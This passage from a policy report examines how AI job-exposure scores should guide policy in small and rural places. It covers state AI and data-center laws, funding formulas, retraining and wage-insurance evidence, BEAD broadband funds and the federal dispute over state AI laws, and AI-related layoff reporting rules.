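Demand for regulation also extends beyond exposed places. In the Annenberg survey, 68 percent of Americans, including 58 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The more likely obstacle to regulation in the Senate is that AI and jobs are a low priority in less exposed states. This is an inference from the polls, since nobody seems to have compared senators' votes on AI with their states' exposure.

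### Which states pass AI laws

Digital Planet finds that the states most at risk of job loss pass four times as many AI laws as the safest states. These laws may have little to do with jobs, so the difference may not mean that exposed workers get more protection where they are numerous. In its appendix, Digital Planet describes AI legislation as bills that regulate state agencies' own use of AI, address automated decisions in areas such as welfare benefits, or create a chief AI officer or similar post. Such a law might protect someone applying for food assistance, but it would do little for a hospital billing clerk.

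Exposed states may also pass more laws of every kind. Suppose one state passes 1,000 laws and another passes 250, and 2 percent of each state's laws concern AI. The first state has four times as many AI laws, 20 against 5, but its legislators are no more interested in the subject. Legislatures in large, wealthy states tend to have more staff and longer sessions, while those in North Dakota and Nevada hold regular sessions only every other year. A fair test would compare AI's share of all laws and count AI laws about employment separately.

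Laws on data centers do not follow exposure in this way. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and over 100 local communities had adopted moratoriums by the time Bahar and Wright published their findings. PBS reports that New York's Democratic governor ordered a one-year ban on large data centers. In Texas, the Republican governor told regulators to make sure data centers did not raise residents' bills, and promised to end a state tax break worth over $1 billion a year.

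### What this means for rules

If these patterns hold, AI rules about workers will probably come first from exposed, mostly Democratic states, and any federal limit on state AI laws would fall hardest on them. Rules about electricity, water, land and tax breaks will probably come from both parties and from many states with low exposure. This is a forecast from the evidence above, not a measured result.

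Rural workers might then get little protection from either track. Suppose California required employers to give notice before replacing staff with AI. A clerk in Mississippi would benefit only if a national employer applied the same policy everywhere or Congress passed a similar law. If a rural hospital there outsourced its billing to a company in Texas, the California rule would cover neither the hospital nor the company. Limits on data centers might lower the clerk's electricity bill but would not help the clerk find another job.

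Clerks are also too few to make the issue matter in a local election. Only about 4 percent of workers in an average area are in the group that Manning and Aguirre consider most vulnerable. The vulnerable clerks in all such areas add up to a large group, but they are spread across hundreds of places. Candidates have much more reason to talk about a data center that raises every household's power bill.

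## How should policy use exposure scores in small places?

Exposure scores can help officials decide which occupations and places to look at first. They are a poor basis for dividing money or deciding who gets help, because they do not measure job loss and are least accurate in small counties. Programs that help people who have lost a job, whatever the cause, avoid both problems. So far, states have used the scores mainly for monitoring.

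### Who already plans with the scores

Tennessee has gone furthest in using exposure scores. In November 2025, its AI advisory council sent the governor an action plan for using AI in state government, education and industry, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (2025). MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) reports that the plan "formally adopted" the Iceberg Index as the framework for monitoring AI's effect on the state's workforce. That description comes from the index's developers, who have an interest in its use. The developers also worked with North Carolina and Utah.

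No public record appears to show that any of the three states has allocated money, chosen where to offer training or changed a law because of the index. Heartland Forward's *Lessons for Heartland States from the AI Tennessee Summit* describes $50 million for AI-related infrastructure in Tennessee but does not link the money to the index.

The Iceberg Index also has a weakness as a monitoring tool. It compares workers' skills with what AI tools can do, so a state's score can rise when developers release new tools, even if no employer there buys them. MIT Media Lab plans to extend the index to every ZIP code. In rural areas, this would probably make the map more detailed without adding much evidence, since surveys of local occupations are already thin for whole counties.

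California uses exposure scores in a way that suits small places better. Equitable Growth describes a tracker, built with the state's employment department, that sorts unemployment claims by how exposed the claimants are to AI. Claims rose among highly exposed workers who were highly educated, worked in San Francisco or worked in technology. The tracker's creators warn that other changes in the economy could explain the pattern. But it tracks people who have lost work, and a similar tracker could show whether claims from clerks are rising in a group of rural counties.

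### How the formula moves the money

Suppose a state has $100 million to help workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to cope with losing a job. Two places qualify. One is a metropolitan area with a million workers, of whom 3.9 percent, or 39,000, are vulnerable. The other is a college town with 20,000 workers, of whom 6.9 percent, or 1,380, are vulnerable.

| How the state divides the money | Metro area gets | Per vulnerable worker | College town gets | Per vulnerable worker |
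|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of vulnerable workers | $97 million | $2,480 | $3 million | $2,480 |
| By vulnerable share of workers | $36 million | $930 | $64 million | $46,300 |
| By number, counting each of the town's workers twice | $93 million | $2,390 | $7 million | $4,790 |

Dividing the money by the number of vulnerable workers gives each of them the same amount, but the town's $3 million may not be enough to run a training center. Dividing it by the share of workers who are vulnerable gives each vulnerable worker in the town 50 times as much as one in the city. The research on job loss does not support a difference that large.

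The third formula accounts for the greater harm of losing a job where there are few other employers. The weight of two is only an illustration, and choosing a real one would take evidence on how much more workers lose from displacement in small markets than in large ones. A state could also set a minimum grant so that a small place can afford at least one caseworker.

A formula based on exposure alone would do worse than any of these, because it would favor cities such as San Jose, where exposed workers tend to have savings and many other employers nearby.

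Cutoffs are also risky because a county could gain or lose its whole grant depending on who happened to answer a survey. Suppose the state helps only counties where at least 5 percent of workers are vulnerable. A survey of 150 workers in a county exactly at the cutoff would find 7 or 8 vulnerable people on average, but by chance it could easily find 3 or 12, which is 2 or 8 percent. That range is wider than the true differences between most places.

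Equitable Growth describes exposure scores as "conjecture", "not measurements", but accepts that they can help the government choose where to direct support until better data exist. Using them this way is reasonable for a small pilot program, which officials can correct, but less so for a permanent formula.

### What retraining has achieved

Ordinary retraining has a mixed record. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports on a federal experiment that randomly assigned people at job centers in 28 local areas to different levels of help. Over 30 months, one-to-one help from staff, such as career counseling, raised earnings on average, but access to money for training did not.

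Training designed around particular employers has worked better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized trials of programs that screen applicants, train them for jobs in a growing local industry and help them find work. Participants had substantial, lasting earnings gains. But most of these programs ran in cities, where an industry may hire hundreds of trainees a year. A county with three openings for medical assistants cannot fill a class of 20.

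Rural programs probably need to train people for several occupations at once, share classes among counties, or teach online. They could also pay local employers to train one person at a time. Counseling may be easier to provide, since one adviser can cover several small towns.

Exposure scores could help advisers warn people away from retraining for work that AI may soon do, such as medical coding.

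### Aid modeled on trade adjustment

The United States has already tried helping workers who lose jobs because of foreign trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a group of laid-off workers, their union or their employer could ask the Labor Department to investigate whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. If the department found that it had, the workers could get paid training, longer income support, and money for job searches and moving. The program's authority to accept new groups lapsed in July 2022.

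Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) studies Trade Adjustment Assistance using the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved more cases than others. Workers whose case went to a lenient investigator were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Hyman estimates that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, though the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. In the hardest-hit regions, the program also made workers more likely to change industry and move.

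Investigators for the trade program could check import records and ask customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers, but no comparable record exists for AI. If a rural hospital outsources its billing to a company that uses AI, the hospital may not know how much the software contributed to the job losses. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. An AI version of the program that required proof of the cause could turn down the billing clerks who most need help.

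The simplest solution is to help displaced workers whatever the cause. This costs more because more people qualify, but it also covers a school bus driver who loses a job when state revenue falls.

Wage insurance, a smaller part of the trade program, looks especially useful for older clerks in small towns. Under its latest rules, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk who went from $40,000 to $30,000 would get $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the long run, and the program roughly paid for itself through higher taxes and lower unemployment benefits. Workers can use wage insurance without a college nearby, but they have to find a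 new job first.

### Helping places

The Tennessee Valley Authority, the best-known American example of investing in a place, built dams, roads and other infrastructure in a poor rural region from the 1930s. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2014) compared the Authority's counties with similar ones elsewhere. Farm employment grew while federal subsidies lasted and then fell back, but manufacturing employment kept growing for decades afterward. Nationally, losses in places that would otherwise have had the factories offset the gains from clustering them in the valley.

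The Authority's results are encouraging for a region that receives the money, but they are not a reason to expect the same from a data center. A factory cluster attracts suppliers and workers, while a data center in a rural county creates few lasting jobs.

Austin, Glaeser and Summers (2018) find in *Jobs for the Heartland* that a given rise in labor demand increases employment more in areas where a smaller share of people work, and they argue for directing employment subsidies there. This is a reason to choose places by their employment rate, which officials can measure, instead of by their exposure to AI. College towns and state capitals have large shares of vulnerable clerks, but many of these places are otherwise doing well.

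### People or places?

The main argument for helping people rather than places is that workers outside the targeted places may need help too. A laid-off clerk in Dallas with no savings may be worse off than one in a college town, but money tied to the college town does not help the clerk in Dallas. Aid that follows workers also makes it easier for them to move. Spending on places can benefit people who do not need it, for example by raising the value of land that a few families own.

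The argument for helping places is that support for individuals cannot create job openings. If nobody else competed for the jobs, two more openings would raise the chance that the medical coder in the earlier example finds a suitable job by about 15 percentage points in a town that had two openings, and by 2 points in a city that had 20. Many older workers will not move, and when families do, the local school loses pupils.

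These arguments support different programs, so a state can use more than one. Income support, wage insurance and counseling can go to anyone who loses a job. Money for employers, roads or training centers can go to places with low employment, long distances between employers or a recent large layoff. A state can run both kinds of program without exposure scores, though the scores could help it prepare. For example, a town where most clerks work for one hospital could plan shared training with neighboring towns before any layoffs.

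### Broadband and AI training

Broadband is the largest current federal investment in rural connections. Congress provided $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 the government had approved every state's and territory's final plan. Under those plans, $18.2 billion would go toward connecting 3.79 million locations, or about $4,800 each.

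Faster internet does not necessarily help existing residents. Kolko (2012), in *Broadband and Local Growth*, found that local employment grew more where broadband expanded, especially in sparsely populated areas. But population grew too, and neither the share of adults with a job nor average pay changed. Home-based work did not become more common either, though Kolko's data long predate the pandemic.

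Making internet service affordable may help local workers more than extending the network. Zuo (2021), in *Wired and Hired*, studied a program in which Comcast sold cheap internet to low-income families. Where the program was available, eligible people were more likely to have jobs and earned more.

Some of the broadband money could pay for lessons in using AI. The evidence for such training is thinner, but employers seem to matter. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard report a Danish survey of 11 exposed occupations in which 83 percent of workers used AI chatbots where their employer encouraged it, compared with 47 percent elsewhere. Part of that gap may exist because employers encourage AI where it is most useful. They also found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours, so training may raise AI use in small towns without raising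 incomes. A course for small-firm owners and the clerks who run town offices may achieve more than a general class, because these people can decide how their workplace uses AI.

### Federal pressure on state AI laws

Unspent money from the BEAD program has become part of a dispute over who may regulate AI. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states pay for their networks. ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding* adds that federal agencies must consider similar conditions for other discretionary grants.

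Stateside estimates the leftover broadband money at about $22.5 billion, an average of $400 million for each of the 56 states and territories. Under the original guidance, states could spend it on helping people get online, upgrading infrastructure and developing the workforce. These are among the main uses that could help rural workers adapt to AI.

The condition could therefore cost rural residents money because of laws aimed mostly at employers and technology companies in cities. If New York lost its share over an AI law, for example, a community college near the Canadian border could lose funds for computer classes. Residents of Wyoming, which is less likely to pass such a law, would face less risk.

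So far this is only a threat, and at the end of August it was still unclear how the Commerce Department would enforce the condition. In September, the agency running the program announced a new round of network construction. It left other uses to later guidance, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting on September 30, when senators from both parties pressed for an answer.

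The condition may also fail in court. An expert quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* raised the constitutional questions of whether a state's AI laws are closely enough related to the purpose of a broadband program and whether withholding the money would improperly coerce states.

Congress could settle more of the dispute over state AI laws than an executive order can. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill by late November, is narrower than the executive actions. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.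 It would preserve state rules for businesses that use AI, so laws requiring employers to disclose AI-related layoffs would probably survive. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, wants to let states keep any rules that are stronger than the federal ones. Democrats will control the House from January.

### Would job reports reach small employers?

Several governments want employers to report how AI affects jobs. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, describes rules in New York, California and Connecticut that add AI to the notices employers must file before large layoffs. The table lists those rules and two proposals, with size limits from the underlying layoff-notice laws.

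| Measure | Which employers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | 50 or more full-time workers, generally for 25 or more job losses | In force since 2025 |
| California SB 951 | 75 or more workers, generally for 50 or more job losses | Signed September 30, 2026; takes effect July 2027 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers that must file layoff notices, generally those with 100 or more workers | In force since October 2026 |
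| New York AI Labor Information Act | Publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed the legislature; unsigned on August 27, 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Major companies and federal agencies | Introduced in the Senate in November 2025 and in the House in June 2026 |

Layoff notices have provided little information about AI. No employer cited AI in a New York notice in the year after the change. Nationally, companies gave AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts announced in 2026 through November, about a fifth of the total, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, reported by Giella. Either few AI-related cuts in New York were large enough to require a notice, or employers were reluctant to tick the box for AI.

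Layoff notices work poorly in rural places because most job losses there are small. A hospital with 200 staff that cut ten billing jobs would not file a notice in any of the three states, and a bank that replaced two retiring tellers with software wouldn't either.

New York's AI Labor Information Act would capture more of these changes by requiring annual reports on workers displaced, hours cut or added, jobs created and positions left unfilled because of AI (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). The first reports would be due on March 1, 2027 (Thompson Coburn, *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*).

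The 50-employee threshold applies to the whole business, so a national chain would have to report on its store in a small town. An independent feed store, dental office or accounting firm usually would not. Because the act covers businesses, it appears to leave out county offices and school districts, some of the largest rural employers of clerks. The reports also would not reliably show jobs that moved to a vendor, since a hospital could truthfully report that it had outsourced its billing and used no AI.

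Lowering the threshold would not fix much. A firm with 12 employees may not know whether AI was the reason it didn't replace a bookkeeper, and thousands of rough guesses would be costly to collect. The published results might also be too broad to be useful, because the state would report by region, industry and business size, and a region could combine a city with the farm counties around it.

A better approach for small employers would be an annual survey of a representative sample, including local governments. The federal government already asks businesses whether AI has changed their number of employees.

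### Data that would fix the errors

Exposure scores can misstate small places because of gaps in the data, and some are cheaper to fill than others.

The most useful step may be to add each worker's occupation and hours to the records that employers send to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter. Most states collect pay but not occupation. With these additions, a state could see whether clerks in small counties were losing jobs or hours compared with other workers, without asking anyone whether AI was responsible. The records cover most small private firms, hospitals and local governments, but leave out the self-employed and some farms. Small employers would need time to adapt, and offices would have to combine data from several counties to protect people's privacy.

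Larger household samples would improve county exposure scores, but the cost rises quickly, because halving the error from chance takes four times as many respondents. In a county with 800 workers, going from 150 respondents to 600 would mean interviewing three-quarters of the workers. Statisticians could instead group similar counties, such as farming counties in one part of a state, and publish a range for each group.

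Farms need their own survey questions, because even the planned expansion of the government's employer survey would leave out the owners who do most of the paperwork. The Agriculture Department could add questions about chatbots, bookkeeping software and hours of office work to its survey of farm technology. Unlike employment figures, the answers would show whether AI saves farm families time.

Surveys of AI use should report results separately for large metropolitan, small metropolitan, micropolitan and rural counties. The Census Bureau could do this for businesses by combining several rounds of its existing survey, since a single round would include too few rural firms. A household survey could ask people whether they use AI for work, on a phone or a computer, and whether their employer provides it. Microsoft's county estimates do not report work use separately. A county could use such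 figures to tell whether its clerks have no use for AI, have no access to it or use it without their employer's knowledge.
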